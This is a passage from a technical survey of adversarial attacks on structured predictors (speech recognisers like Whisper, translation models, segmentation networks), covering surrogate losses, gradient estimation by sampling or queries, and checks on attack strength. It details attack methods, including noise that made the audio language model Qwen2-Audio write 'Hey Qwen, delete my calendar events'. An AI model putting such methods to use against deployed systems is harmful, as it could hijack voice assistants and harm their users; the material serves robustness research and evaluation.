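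The improved attack is only certain to work against greedy decoding. Suppose a recogniser assigns probability 0.6 to the blank and 0.4 to "a" in each of three frames. A greedy decoder picks three blanks and returns an empty transcript, but the six alignments of "a" have a total probability of 0.69, so a beam search that adds up alignments would return "a". If the attacker's target is the empty transcript, the hinge loss is zero but the attack fails against the beam search. If the target is "a", the CTC loss is only 0.37 but the attack fails against the greedy decoder. The attacker should therefore choose the loss to match the decoder and check the result with that decoder.

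### Teacher-forced losses for encoder-decoders

For an encoder-decoder, the counterpart of the CTC loss is teacher-forced cross-entropy:

−Σ ln p(yₜ | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Teacher forcing means the decoder receives the correct earlier tokens at every step, regardless of its own predictions. Computing the sum takes only one pass through the network and no search.

In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) maximised this loss with 200 steps of PGD on 75 LibriSpeech recordings. They set the budget as a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the overall size of the recording with that of the perturbation. The recording is 100 times as large as the perturbation at 40 decibels and 56 times as large at 35 decibels.

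| Model | Parameters | Word error rate, no attack | At 40 dB | At 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny.en | 39 million | 3.4% | 87.8% | 99.0% |
| Whisper small.en | 244 million | 1.9% | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | 165 million | 2.4% | 63.2% | 75.9% |

Whisper's huge training set helped it against random noise but gave it no clear advantage against adversarial attacks over a SpeechBrain model of similar size. The larger Whisper models made fewer errors under attack, though the attack may need more than 200 steps to work on them.

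It was hard to make Whisper output a chosen sentence by minimising that sentence's cross-entropy, because the first token was especially hard to change. Olivier and Raj doubled the weight on that token, and the attack then succeeded on 14 of 17 recordings with the large model. The extra weight makes sense because, under teacher forcing, the loss on the later tokens is computed as if the target's opening were already in place, so it can be very low even when the model begins a different sentence.

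An untargeted attack has the opposite trouble, because, as in segmentation, cross-entropy spends most of its gradient on what is already wrong. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, used another teacher-forced loss for translation models:

Σ ln(1 − pₜ), with pₜ = p(yₜ | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term of this loss is the log-probability of a mistake at step t, given that all earlier tokens are correct. Its derivative with respect to the correct token's score has size pₜ, compared with 1 − pₜ for cross-entropy. A correct token with p = 0.99 therefore gets a weight of 0.99 from this loss and 0.01 from cross-entropy, and at p = 0.01 the weights are reversed. This concentrates the gradient on tokens the attack has not yet changed, much as the masked losses for segmentation do. The drawback is that a word the attacker cannot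 change keeps nearly full weight throughout the attack.

### Where these losses part from the word error rate

The likelihood of the correct transcript can fall sharply without changing the output. In the three-frame example, suppose an attack changes the probabilities of n, o and blank to 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35 in frame 1 and to 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35 in frame 3. The probability of "no" drops from 0.519 to 0.244, and its CTC loss more than doubles, to 1.41. But "no" is still the most probable transcript, ahead of "n" and "o" at 0.226 each, and greedy decoding still returns it.

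Insertions cause a different mismatch. Like a dropped word, an extra "please" before "open the door" shifts every later word but counts as only one error. A loss that fixes a symbol for each position or frame treats all the later words as wrong. Teacher-forced cross-entropy does not, because it gives the decoder "open" after the first step, so "the" and "door" can remain as likely as before. But it doesn't evaluate the text that the real decoder produces after a mistake, when it continues from its own wrong words and may repeat itself or invent whole phrases. In tests by Olivier and Raj, Whisper tiny reached a word error rate of 103%, which is only possible with insertions.

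Many systems also add an external language model to the search, so that the score becomes

ln P(y | x) + λ · ln P_LM(y)

where λ is a weight. The second term doesn't depend on the audio. For a fixed pair of transcripts it shifts the score gap by a constant and leaves the gradient's direction unchanged. But an attack can stop too early if it ignores the shift. Suppose "open the dour" has moved ahead of "open the door" by 1 on the acoustic score, while the language model favours "door" by 5. The hinge loss is zero and the transcript is still correct. The language model should therefore have a part in choosing the alternative output and in deciding when to stop.

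All the untargeted losses so far need the correct transcript, which an attacker on live speech doesn't have yet. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) uses a large language model to predict the coming words from those already spoken. The full system produces a three-second perturbation in 0.6 seconds on average, and using the predicted words increases its effect by up to 20 percentage points.

### Results on current models

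Recent attacks use both whole-sentence losses and much narrower ones. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on speech recognisers that companies adapt from a public model with their own data and keep private. They ran PGD on the public model, maximising its CTC loss or cross-entropy, and played the resulting recordings to the private one. The targets were two Whisper models and two CTC-type models, adapted to Polish, Portuguese and Arabic.

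The loss in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) is the log-probability that Whisper's first output is the end-of-text token, averaged over many recordings. Maximising it produces one 0.64-second snippet of noise that an attacker can put in front of any speech to make Whisper return an empty transcript.

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. For untargeted attacks, they maximised the squared distance between the encoder's features with and without the noise. This loss does not depend on the text, so it can be computed without running the language model.

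| Attack | Model | Budget | Word error rate before | Word error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nafez and colleagues, CTC or cross-entropy | Four adapted recognisers | At least 27 dB | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Wong and Shen, end-of-text token | Whisper tiny.en | Snippet, ε = 0.005 | About 35% | 96.9% |
| Wong and Shen, end-of-text token | Whisper small.en | Snippet, ε = 0.005 | About 35% | 96.4% |
| Sadasivan and colleagues, encoder distance | Qwen2-Audio | ε = 0.01 | 21% with random noise | 28% |

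The first row shows that attacks using the ordinary training losses remain dangerous even when the attacker never queries the target. The budget is fairly generous, though, since at 27 decibels the perturbation is 2.5 to 4.5 times as large as in the tests by Olivier and Raj. Nafez and colleagues propose a defence that trains the private model on attacks against the public one. It lowered the average error rate under attack to 27.8%.

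The end-of-text loss works because a single token determines whether the model outputs any others. An empty transcript has a word error rate of 100%, so a muting attack can't raise the rate above that. This narrow loss also seems easier to defend against. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), an earlier muting attack reached a word error rate of 99.52% on Whisper-small, the highest on the undefended model. After adversarial training, the rate under that attack fell close to the rate on clean speech. Wong and Shen's snippets also did not transfer between the two sizes of Whisper.

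Whisper's language token is another weak point. It tells the decoder which language to write, so Olivier and Raj could attack it as an ordinary classification problem. Thirty steps of PGD at 45 decibels pushed the word error rate of Whisper medium above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian. The damage was smaller for better-represented languages.

The encoder distance did little better than random noise. Sadasivan and colleagues measured the error rate against the model's own transcript of the clean audio, and the results varied greatly between clips. If the spreads they give are standard deviations over their 2,000 test clips, the 7-point advantage over random noise is only about two standard errors. The loss may not be the only reason, since they optimised the noise on 100 other clips instead of fitting it to each recording, but encoder features can change a lot without changing any words in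 the transcript.

The targeted attack was far more effective. It minimised the perplexity of a chosen output. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean cross-entropy per token, so the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction. Two seconds of noise with ε = 0.01, played to the model without any speech, made it write "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" with all ten random seeds.

### Translation and the problem of discrete text

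An attacker can change a sound wave by a tiny amount, but words are discrete. A translation model turns each input word into a vector, called its embedding. The loss has a gradient with respect to that vector, but nearly all points in the vector space don't correspond to any word.

In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) first tried to optimise the word vectors freely and replace each with the nearest real word at the end. In a test on text summarisation, all 100 attempts failed. They then projected the vectors back onto real words after every step, and added one penalty to keep most words unchanged and another to keep the vectors near the vocabulary.

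Their two losses are hinge losses on the decoder's scores. Let zₜ(w) be the score of word w at output position t, and sₜ the word that the model originally wrote there. To change the whole output, the attacker minimises

Σ over t of max( zₜ(sₜ) − highest score of any other word, −κ )

where κ is a safety margin. A position stops contributing once another word leads by κ. To force a keyword k into the output, the attacker minimises

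min over t of max( highest score of any other word − zₜ(k), −κ )

If the keyword's score trails the leading word's by 6, 2 and 5 at three positions, the loss uses only the second position, because it needs the smallest change. With several keywords, their losses are added together, and a mask removes positions that a keyword already occupies so that two keywords can't take the same one.

On 500 English sentences translated into German, the first attack succeeded on 89.4% and changed 3.5 words on average. Forcing one keyword into the translation always worked and required an average of 1.8 changes. Forcing three worked on 69.6% of the sentences and required 5.3. These are large edits, since the sentences averaged only 11.5 words. The first attack also counts as successful when no word in the translation stays in its old position, and one extra word at the start can be enough to shift all the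 others.

A bigger problem is that the edits can change the meaning. To make a translation contain "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits"), the attack replaced "swim trunks jump" with "dog Leon comes". To put "police arrest" into a summary, it wrote "detectives" and "apprehended" into the source. It is hardly a mistake for a model to mention a dog when the edited source does. Cheng and colleagues argue that the meaning survived because a sentiment classifier's output changed for only 2.2% of the sentences in one test, but a sentence's subject can change completely without affecting its sentiment.

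The usual measures of translation quality hide this problem. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. If an attacker changes "the child is asleep" to "the child is awake", a perfect translator produces a different sentence and its BLEU score against the old reference falls. Michel and colleagues therefore require an attack to destroy more meaning in the output than in the input. With both measures on a scale from 0 to 100, an attack succeeds if

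similarity of the two inputs + relative fall in output quality > 100

They measured both with chrF, which compares short character sequences. It agreed better with human judgements than BLEU did, with a correlation of 0.586 compared with 0.415 for French inputs. The table shows the results of their attack on a French-English model after three replacements per sentence.

| Allowed replacements | Input similarity | Fall in output quality | Sum |
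|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 74.3 | 25.6 | 99.9 |
| One of the ten nearest words | 77.6 | 15.2 | 92.8 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 86.6 | 23.6 | 110.2 |

The unrestricted attack damages the translation most, but it damages the input just as much. Only the letter swaps pass the test, and even that result warrants some caution because chrF's correlation with human judgement was only 0.383 for letter swaps.

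All three attacks use the ln(1 − p) loss and differ only in the permitted words. To choose a replacement, they estimate the gain from putting word v in place of word w as

(embedding of v − embedding of w) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the embedding of w. One backward pass is thus enough to rank every possible replacement at every position. For text, the choice of permitted replacements can matter as much as the surrogate.

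### Task loss estimation

Bahdanau, Serdyuk and colleagues (2015), in *Task Loss Estimation for Sequence Prediction*, trained a speech recogniser with a loss that follows the edit distance token by token. They interpret the model's score F(x, y′) as an estimate of the task loss of y′, so the decoder looks for the lowest score. Their basic surrogate measures the estimation error at just two outputs, the correct one and the prediction:

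|F(x, y)| + |ℓ(ŷ, y) − F(x, ŷ)|

If the prediction's score is no higher than the correct output's, this surrogate is an upper bound on the task loss. For example, with F(x, y) = 0.4, F(x, ŷ) = 0.3 and a task loss of 1, the bound is 0.4 + (1 − 0.3) = 1.1. Osokin and colleagues also fit scores to task losses, but for every possible output.

For sequences, Bahdanau and colleagues split the target into steps. The optimistic loss of an unfinished transcript is the lowest edit distance that any continuation could still reach, and the target for a token is the amount by which it raises this minimum. They used characters, but words are easier to follow. If the correct transcript is "open the door", the targets are:

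| Output so far | Next: "open" | Next: "the" | Next: "door" | Next: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| open | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| please | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, neither "open" nor "the" adds another error, since "please" may be an extra word or a substitute for "open". The targets adjust to an inserted word instead of marking every later word as wrong. The training loss is the squared difference between the decoder's outputs and these targets, summed over all tokens along the model's greedy output.

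Compared with cross-entropy training, this lowered the character error rate on read newspaper sentences from 6.8% to 5.9% and the word error rate from 19.5% to 18.0%. The advantage disappeared with a large external language model added, with word error rates of 9.6% and 9.3%.

None of the speech and translation attacks above uses task loss estimation. Maximising the basic surrogate would be a poor attack because it is another upper bound. For example, if F is 3 for the correct transcript and higher for all others, the surrogate is 3 + 3 = 6, even though the output is perfect.

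The step-by-step targets look more useful, even against a model trained with cross-entropy. An attacker could decode the current recording, find the tokens with a positive target at each decoding step, and maximise the logarithm of their total probability. When only one token is harmless, this is the ln(1 − p) loss. Unlike that loss, it would still be computed on the model's own output after a mistake, and a correct continuation after an inserted word would count as correct. Each attack step would need one greedy decoding. For Whisper, the loss would count wrong tokens rather than wrong words, so a long word made of four tokens could count four times as much as a one-token word.

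## Estimating the gradient by sampling outputs or querying the model

Some task losses have no convenient differentiable formula, and some attackers cannot compute gradients through the model. In either case, an attacker can replace the task loss with its average under random noise and estimate the gradient of that average from samples. The probit loss averages over noise on the parameters, but its formula gives the gradient with respect to the parameters, which an attacker cannot change. Noise on the outputs or on the input gives a gradient with respect to the input.

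### Averaging over the model's outputs

Suppose a speech recogniser drew its transcript at random from its own probabilities P(y′ | x) instead of returning the best one. Its expected task loss would be

E = Σ P(y′ | x) · ℓ(y′, y)

The task loss of each finished transcript is a constant, so only the probabilities change with x, and they change smoothly. Since ∇P = P · ∇ ln P, the gradient is

∇ₓE = Σ P(y′ | x) · ℓ(y′, y) · ∇ₓ ln P(y′ | x)

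This is again an average over transcripts drawn from the model, so samples can estimate it. Statisticians call it the score-function gradient (their "score" is the gradient of a log-probability, not g), and in reinforcement learning the method is known as REINFORCE. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ∇ₓ ln P is zero, and subtracting a constant from the loss does not change the result. The usual choice is E itself:

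∇ₓE = Σ P(y′ | x) · [ℓ(y′, y) − E] · ∇ₓ ln P(y′ | x)

If the probabilities are a softmax of the scores, the derivative of E with respect to the score of y′ is P(y′ | x) · [ℓ(y′, y) − E]. The attack therefore raises the scores of transcripts whose loss is above the average, E, and lowers the others.

If three transcripts have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and word error rates 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the expected word error rate is 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.133. The last two columns give the Houdini gradient for the same scores, each using one of the two wrong transcripts as the alternative output.

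| Transcript | Probability | Word error rate | Expected loss | Houdini, "open a door" | Houdini, "open a door now" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open the door | 0.7 | 0 | −0.093 | −0.061 | −0.040 |
| open a door | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0 |
| open a door now | 0.1 | 2/3 | 0.053 | 0 | 0.040 |

"Open a door now" is half as probable as "open a door" but gets the larger push, because its error rate is much further above the average. With Houdini's single pair, the task loss changes only the gradient's length, which the sign step discards. Here, the task loss determines the relative weights of the wrong transcripts, so it still affects the gradient's direction.

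The proportions also change during the attack. If the probabilities become 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the expected error rate is 1/3 and the gradients are −0.033, 0 and 0.033. The attack stops pushing towards "open a door", whose error rate now equals the expected error rate, and pushes towards the worse transcript instead. A Houdini attack would make this switch only if the attacker chose a new alternative output.

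A real recogniser has too many possible transcripts to sum over. Sampling them instead works poorly at the start of an attack, when the model is usually confident and correct. With the probabilities in the table, all four samples in a set of four are correct 24% of the time, and the estimated gradient is then exactly zero. If the correct transcript has probability 0.9999, even 100 samples are all correct 99% of the time.

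### Minimum word error rate training

Speech researchers developed these estimates for training, which uses the gradient with respect to the parameters to lower the expected error. *Optimizing expected word error rate via sampling for speech recognition* (Shannon, 2017) sampled 100 transcripts per training step from a lattice, a compact graph of plausible transcripts. Earlier methods computed the expected edit distance over the lattice exactly, but became impractical beyond about 10 to 20 words. On queries to Google Home devices, the sampled method reached a word error rate of 6.2%, compared with 6.6% for a well-tuned method that counted wrong time frames instead of wrong words.

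The other approximation keeps only the N best transcripts from a beam search and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-based Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues, 2017) compared the two on voice search. Sampling roughly halved the expected number of word errors on held-out recordings, but the beam search's word error rate rose. With N-best lists, the word error rate on those recordings fell by about 10%, and lists of four transcripts worked about as well as longer ones. On the test set, one model improved from 8.1% to 7.5% and another from 7.2% to 6.9%. Training needed some ordinary cross-entropy in the loss to stay stable.

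Prabhavalkar and colleagues suspect that sampling did badly because it includes improbable transcripts that a beam search never returns. An attacker, who tries to raise the error rate instead of lowering it, faces the same mismatch. Suppose the correct transcript has probability 0.1 and 900 completely wrong ones have probability 0.001 each. The expected error rate is 0.9, but an exact decoder returns the correct transcript, so its actual error rate is 0. If only the four most probable transcripts are kept and their probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the correct one has probability 0.97 and the expected error rate is 0.03.

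N-best lists also solve the problem of identical samples, since the transcripts on a list all differ. If the list contains only the correct transcript y and one wrong transcript z, the expected loss is

ℓ(z, y) / (1 + exp(δg))

This is the Houdini loss with a logistic curve in place of the normal curve, so using a longer list extends Houdini from one wrong output to several. The logistic curve also falls off more slowly, so in 32-bit arithmetic its gradient rounds to zero at a score gap of about 100, compared with about 14 for the unscaled Houdini loss.

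An attacker would run a beam search on the perturbed recording, add the correct transcript to the list if it is missing, compute the edit distances, and backpropagate the weighted sum of the scores. There appears to be no published attack of this kind on a speech recogniser, but *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) uses the score-function gradient of an expected reward to attack language models.

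### Noise on the scores

Adding noise to the scores can produce the same average. If every output's score receives independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the output with the highest noisy score follows exactly the softmax distribution. Keshet and colleagues point out that sampling directly from a softmax over structures is provably hard in general, while the noise method only requires finding the highest-scoring output.

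Sampling a separate noise value for each of 10³⁰ label maps is infeasible. *Learning Maximum-A-Posteriori Perturbation Models for Structured Prediction in Polynomial Time* (Ghoshal and Honorio, 2018) therefore lets the decoder choose only among a small random set of outputs, which gives the softmax distribution over that set. The paper proves guarantees for training but does not consider attacks.

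Segmentation models that score each pixel separately are easy to sample, because one can draw each pixel's label independently. If the loss is the share of wrong pixels, an attacker doesn't need to sample at all, because the expected loss has a formula (the Tsallis loss with q = 0). For the mIoU, an attacker would have to sample whole label maps, and the estimate is noisy. On an image with n pixels, changing one label typically changes the loss by about 1/n, while the random labels of all the other pixels change it by about 1/√n. The attacker would therefore need roughly n sampled maps to detect the effect of one pixel.

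### Noise on the input

All the estimates so far need gradients of the model's log-probabilities. An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the results can add the noise to the input instead. Let u contain one standard normal number per input value, and let σ be the size of the noise. The smoothed task loss is

J(x) = average over u of ℓ(ŷ(x + σu), y)

The derivation is the same as for the probit gradient, with x in place of the parameters. Because the noise now has size σ, differentiating its density gives a factor of u/σ instead of u:

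∇J(x) = average over u of [u · ℓ(ŷ(x + σu), y)] / σ

Each noise vector costs one query and needs nothing but the finished output. Evolution strategies, a family of optimisation methods, use this estimator, usually with pairs of opposite noise vectors:

u · [ℓ(ŷ(x + σu), y) − ℓ(ŷ(x − σu), y)] / 2σ

Pairing removes the large error that a constant loss adds to the estimate. Suppose the loss is 0.3 everywhere near a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and σ is 0.01. The true gradient is zero, but a single unpaired estimate has a length of about 0.3 × √150,528 / 0.01, or 11,640. A paired estimate is exactly zero because the two losses cancel.

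Pairing does not remove the noise from the choice of direction. If the loss is linear near x with gradient a, each pair gives the estimate (a · u)u. Its average is a, and its average squared length is (n + 2)‖a‖², where n is the number of input values. The mean squared error after N pairs is therefore

(n + 1) · ‖a‖² / N

The attacker needs about n pairs, which is 300,000 queries for this image, to make the error no larger than the gradient itself. A ten-step attack would take three million queries. With 1,000 queries per step, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about 0.06, so each step gains about 6% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient.

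The usual alternative, finite differences, changes one input value at a time. *Who is Real Bob?* (2019), which attacks speaker recognition, uses evolution strategies instead because they need far fewer queries. On a linear loss, the two methods have about the same accuracy for the same number of queries, so evolution strategies save queries there only by accepting a less accurate gradient direction. On a task loss with jumps, their random directions have an advantage because changing a single pixel or audio sample rarely changes the output.

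Smoothing also leaves regions where the loss is flat in practice. Suppose only one wrong output is possible, and the model switches to it across a linear boundary at distance d from x. The smoothed loss is then Φ(−d/σ) times the task loss of that output. About one query in 44 crosses the boundary if d is 2σ, but only one in 3.5 million if d is 5σ. The other queries return a loss of zero.

On an image of this size, a white-box attack's sign step can move 388ε towards the boundary, while random noise with σ = ε typically moves only ε. A boundary 100ε away is therefore within the attacker's budget, but the samples won't reach it. Samples with a larger σ could reach it, but they would be far outside the budget.

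This problem is less severe in segmentation than in speech recognition. A large label map nearly always has some pixels that are close to changing label, so the mIoU changes on most queries, while a three-word transcript often stays the same.

### Comparing the four kinds of noise

| Noise on | What the method averages | Decodings per gradient estimate | Access needed | Use on structured predictors |
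|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Task loss of predictions from noisy copies of the model | One per copy; about 2,000 in the phoneme recogniser | Parameters | Training; also the probit attack with 20 copies in the Houdini paper |
| Scores | Task loss of the output with the highest noisy score | One per noise sample | Scores and their gradients | Training only |
| Outputs | Task loss of outputs drawn from the model's probabilities | One draw per sample, or one beam search for an N-best list | Probabilities and their gradients | Training of speech recognisers; attacks on language models |
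| Inputs | Task loss of predictions on noisy inputs | One query per noise sample, two per pair | Finished outputs | Attacks on segmentation |

### Query attacks on speech recognisers

Attacks that lack access to a speech recogniser's gradients have mostly used evolutionary search, which keeps and recombines the best perturbations found so far. Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, raised the word error rates of DeepSpeech and Kaldi by up to 980%, presumably relative to the original rates. Their search balanced transcription errors against acoustic similarity to the original recording.

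*Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) starts with a genetic algorithm that makes large random mutations, then switches to gradient estimation to finish the attack. This order makes sense because an estimated gradient is most useful once the perturbation is close to the target. The combination gave better adversarial recordings than either method alone, and most were transcribed exactly or almost exactly as the target.

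The main obstacle for these attacks is the number of queries. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) gives about 7,500 queries for SirenAttack, an audio attack that uses the system's scores, and about 10,000 for Occam, which uses only its decisions. *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition* (Biolková and Nguyen, 2022) trains a small network on the results of earlier queries. The attack follows that network's gradient to promising perturbations and needs far fewer queries than other attacks that use only transcripts.

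Another option is to search a smaller space. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) varies the internal phoneme representation of a text-to-speech model instead of the sound wave. The paper reports a 98% success rate and better sound quality than the attacks used for comparison. However, the method generates new speech, so it does not test robustness to changes of limited size in an existing recording.

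### Label-only attacks on segmentation

*Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Shan and colleagues, 2024) tested evolution strategies on models that return only a label for each pixel. The table shows the mIoU on Cityscapes after 200 queries, with each pixel value changed by at most 8.

| Attack | PSPNet | SegFormer | MaskFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 80.4% | 73.9% |
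| Random noise, kept if the mIoU falls | 47.2% | 56.1% | 39.1% |
| Evolution strategies | 47.4% | 55.3% | 52.6% |
| Discrete Linear Attack | 2.1% | 17.8% | 2.8% |

Evolution strategies did about as well as random noise on PSPNet and SegFormer and much worse on MaskFormer. Each gradient estimate used only ten queries, and the variance formula predicts that such an estimate will point in a nearly random direction.

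Chen and colleagues' Discrete Linear Attack searches directly for a perturbation instead of estimating a gradient. It uses the first fifth of its queries to try random patterns of horizontal or vertical stripes that change every value by the full budget. It then flips the sign of the best pattern in smaller and smaller blocks and keeps each flip that lowers the mIoU. Against PSPNet, it lowered the mIoU to 2.14% with 50 queries. Reducing the number of possible perturbations evidently helped far more than estimating a gradient over all pixels.

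*SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) uses a different budget, under which the attack may change only about 5% of the pixels, but by any amount. It maximises the share of pixels whose predicted label differs from the model's original prediction. The paper avoids the mIoU because it is non-smooth and depends on whole sets of pixels. Non-smoothness is a weak reason, since the share of relabelled pixels also moves in jumps. The dependence on sets is a better reason, because the search needs an objective that splits into separate classes, and a count of relabelled pixels splits exactly into one count per class.

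Chen and colleagues found the opposite for their own random search, where mIoU worked better as a guide than pixel accuracy. But that search only compares two mIoU values and doesn't need to divide the credit among classes. Neither paper tests both measures inside SegPAR.

SegPAR searches as follows:

1. Query the original image and record which pixels the model assigns to each class.
2. For each class, give a small network, the agent, the part of the image that contains it. The agent returns a probability for each pixel of that class and for switching each colour channel fully on or off.
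3. Draw pixels and colours from these probabilities, change the image and query the model.
4. Reward the agent for each class separately, and update it with the score-function gradient.
5. When the reward stops improving, keep the best perturbation, restart the agent and add more pixels.

SegPAR takes the score-function gradient with respect to the agent's parameters and averages over perturbations. It is therefore a form of input noise whose distribution adapts to the model.

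SegPAR's reward is the number of newly changed pixels minus the number that have returned to their original label. The reward in an earlier attack, RFPAR, counts every change since the last step. If ten pixels change for the first time, six return to their original label and four move from one wrong label to another, RFPAR's reward is 20. SegPAR's is 4, which is the net increase in pixels with a wrong label.

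Song and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per image and tested 100 images from each dataset. They adapted RFPAR to see only labels.

| Model and dataset | Original mIoU | After RFPAR | After SegPAR | Pixels changed by SegPAR | SegPAR queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 79.3% | 15.3% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 919 |
| DeepLabV3, Cityscapes | 79.8% | 17.6% | 10.1% | 3.3% | 993 |
| SegFormer, Cityscapes | 80.2% | 56.6% | 34.1% | 4.0% | 960 |
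| SETR, Cityscapes | 78.0% | 52.7% | 48.1% | 3.9% | 940 |
| DeepLabV3, Pascal VOC | 86.1% | 46.6% | 23.8% | 2.2% | 680 |

SegPAR was stronger in every row, though only slightly on SETR. The new reward explains only part of this advantage. When Song and colleagues used it in RFPAR, the mIoU of DeepLabV3 after the attack fell from 46.6% to 27.7% on Pascal VOC. On Cityscapes it rose from 17.6% to 21.0%, although the attack also changed fewer pixels there. They think that on large images the search too rarely finds a pixel that earns a reward. Searching class by class shrinks the search space.

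They also compared SegPAR with white-box attacks that change few pixels. SegPAR often beat PGD₀ and came close to the stronger sPGD. Both white-box attacks maximised cross-entropy, which wastes much of its gradient on pixels that are already misclassified, so a better loss might widen sPGD's lead considerably.

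## Judging whether the attack loss was strong enough

When an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack loss may be poor. The task loss stays low in both cases, so an evaluator can't tell which it is from the result alone. A few checks can distinguish the two explanations, and those that take the least compute need only the data from a single run.

### Checks within one run

Plotting the surrogate loss and the task loss at every step can show whether the surrogate is failing. If it is, the surrogate keeps rising while the task loss stays flat. For example, the mean cross-entropy might rise from 1.5 at step 20 to 4.0 at step 100 while the share of wrong pixels rises only from 30% to 31%. The optimiser is working, but raising the surrogate now causes few extra mistakes. If both curves are flat, a vanishing gradient or a local maximum is a more likely cause. If the task loss peaks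 and then falls, the attacker should keep the input from the peak instead of the last one.

In segmentation, this plot takes almost no extra computation because every forward pass already gives the label map. A speech recogniser has to decode the recording for each point on the plot, so an evaluator might add a point only every tenth step.

The next check is how much of the gradient goes to parts of the output that are already wrong. For segmentation, one can add up the lengths of the gradients with respect to the scores of the wrong pixels and divide by the total for all pixels. Suppose there are two classes, 70% of the pixels are correct with a probability of 0.9 for the true class, and 30% are wrong with a probability of 0.1. Under cross-entropy, the wrong pixels' share is

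0.3 · 0.9 / (0.3 · 0.9 + 0.7 · 0.1) = 79%

With the Tsallis loss at q = 0, wrong pixels account for 30% of the gradient, the same as their share of the image. A gradient share far above the proportion of wrong pixels is a warning sign. A share of zero isn't ideal either, because wrong pixels can flip back to correct. These shares are measured only at the scores, and the network may amplify some pixels' gradients more than others on the way back to the input.

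Two signs of vanishing gradients are that many entries of the input gradient are exactly zero and that the input hardly moves. One can test for a numerical cause by dividing all scores by 10 or 100 and running the attack again. If the attack becomes much stronger, the original failure was at least partly numerical. With the Houdini loss, one should also check that the alternative output differs from the correct one.

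### Checks that need more runs

Every model fails if the budget is large enough. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so the model must return the same label map for all of them. The evaluator can therefore raise the budget step by step and conclude that the attack is too weak if the task loss levels off below its maximum.

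Croce and colleagues, for example, attacked a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT, an adversarial training method from 2021. CosPGD left 7.1% of the pixels correctly classified at a budget of 2/255, 6.5% at 4/255 and 4.5% at 8/255. Quadrupling the budget lowered accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points, although their own suite of attacks had already reduced it to 0.2% at 2/255.

A larger budget can also help an attack that gets stuck, as in the shrinking-budget scheme of Croce and colleagues. In their early experiments, larger budgets eventually brought accuracy to zero, so the gradients were still informative. On a robust Pascal VOC model, 300 steps with a shrinking budget almost always beat both 300 steps at a constant budget and three restarts of 100 steps.

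More steps and restarts are still worth trying. If the task loss keeps rising as the steps increase, the attack stopped too early. If restarts end at very different task losses, single runs are getting stuck. Song and colleagues trained a DeepLabV3 model with their EroSeg attack and then tested it with PGD. Its mIoU was 39.88% after ten steps and 26.59% after twenty. The next-best training method scored 26.01% after twenty. Because doubling the steps lowered mIoU by about 13 points, a lead of 0.58 points means little, and a longer attack could change the ranking.

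Finally, the evaluator should change only the loss, keeping the optimiser, steps, starting points and budget the same. If another loss does much more damage, the first attack was weak. For the Houdini loss, the most useful comparison is the plain score difference with the same alternative output, which separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the chosen output.

These checks can expose a weak attack, but passing them does not prove that a model is robust, because a stronger loss may exist that nobody has tried.

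### Combining several losses

Different losses succeed on different images. Suppose one loss leaves 80% of the pixels correct on one image and 40% on another, while a second loss leaves 50% and 70%. Both average 60%. If the evaluator keeps the lower accuracy for each image, the average is (50 + 40)/2 = 45%.

Matyasko and colleagues found this effect within a single family of losses. Combining the results of Tsallis loss runs with different fixed values of q beat the best single value in all nine settings. On the robust Pascal VOC model at 12/255, the combination lowered accuracy from 31.5% to 27.2% and mIoU from 10.2% to 7.3%. Their schedule that changes q during one run left accuracy at 30.7% and mIoU at 9.7%, so it is only a partial substitute for the combination.

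The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) applies the same idea to the three losses that Croce and colleagues proposed: masked cross-entropy, its class-balanced version and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It runs each loss for 300 steps with a shrinking budget and keeps the worst result. On the robust Pascal VOC model at 8/255, SEA reduced accuracy to 71.7% and mIoU to 34.6%, compared with 73.9% and 38.4% for the best single loss on each measure.

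Some of this gain comes from extra computation, because SEA takes 900 steps in total and keeps the most damaging result of three runs, which can't be weaker than any single run. A fair control would give a single loss three restarts of 300 steps. But Croce and colleagues gained little by increasing the number of steps to 500, which suggests that using a variety of losses matters more than taking more steps.

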